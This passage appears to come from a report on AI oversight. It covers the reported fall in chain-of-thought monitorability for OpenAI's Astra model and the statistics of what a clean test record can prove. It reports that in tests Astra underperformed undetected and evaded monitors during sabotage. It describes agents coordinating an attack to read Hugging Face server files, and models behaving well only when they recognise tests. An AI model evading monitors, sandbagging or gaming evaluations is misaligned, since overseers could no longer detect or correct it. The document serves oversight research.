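The investigators learned most of what the agents knew from the agents' *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes before it acts or answers. This source is becoming less informative. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Astra's system card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. Another passage of the card, quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*, defines monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. OpenAI measured it in ordinary conditions and in adversarial ones, where the model had an incentive to evade monitoring.

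OpenAI found that Astra could control its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. In adversarial tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes evaded monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI saw no evidence that the model was hiding messages in innocent-looking text, and it thinks the danger may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also notes that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade.

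This makes the lower number of flags harder to interpret. Suppose a monitor relies partly on the chain of thought, and catches 80% of an older model's misbehaviour but only 40% of a newer model's. The newer model will receive half as many flags even if it misbehaves just as often. Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests, so the improvement may well be real, but the flags alone can't establish it.

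Future models may reveal even less of their reasoning. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same network layers repeatedly, so more of the work can happen without written reasoning. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were alarmed because they feared other companies would copy the design and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. They were not necessarily alarmed by its effect on Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting organization AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

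### What a clean record can show

An overseer who can't rely on a model's statements or reasoning can still use its record of past behavior. By the formula for rare events in the first section, a model that misbehaves in 1% of independent trials has a 4.9% chance of completing 300 without an incident. A clean record of 300 trials therefore rules out a rate of 1% or more at the 5% level, meaning that a model with such a rate would produce that record less than 5% of the time. Ruling out a rate of q at that level takes roughly 3/q clean trials.

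| Rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Clean trials needed if the model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, and recognizes 90% of them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 300 |
| 1% | 300 | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 300,000 |

After one incident, the overseer needs about 470 trials to rule out a 1% rate, instead of the 300 needed with none. In the release case, where the limit is 10% and each release counts as one trial, the overseer would need 29 comparable releases without a serious incident, which few developers will have.

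Testing whether a model discloses its violations takes even more trials, because only trials in which it breaks a rule count. To rule out that the model conceals 10% of its violations, the overseer needs to observe 29 violations, all of them disclosed. If the model breaks a rule in 2% of its tasks, observing 29 violations takes about 1,450 tasks. OpenAI's tests of confessions avoided this problem by provoking misconduct, but a model may disclose provoked violations less often than unprovoked ones.

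The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, but the agents in the Hugging Face incident did not act independently. About 20% of the agents on the message board were taking part in the attack before one of them confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. The share then rose rapidly to more than 90%. Testing 300 agents in isolation would provide little evidence about how they would behave if they could share such a discovery.

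The last column of the table shows what happens when behaviour changes under observation. If a model misbehaves 1% of the time in real use but recognizes nine tests out of ten and behaves well in those, it misbehaves in only 0.1% of tests and has a 74% chance of passing 300 trials without an incident. Suppose the overseer initially believes there is a 20% chance that the model has this 1% rate, and that otherwise it never misbehaves. After 300 clean trials, the 20% falls to about 1% if the model can't recognize tests, but only to about 16% if it recognizes nine out of ten.

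Nobody knows what share of tests a current model recognizes. OpenAI looks for signs of recognition in the chain of thought by counting cases where the model reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored, which it calls *verbalized metagaming*. When the model also acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the test, OpenAI calls it *oversight gaming*. Both measures depend on what the model writes down, so a model that writes down less may score lower even if it recognizes as many tests. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".
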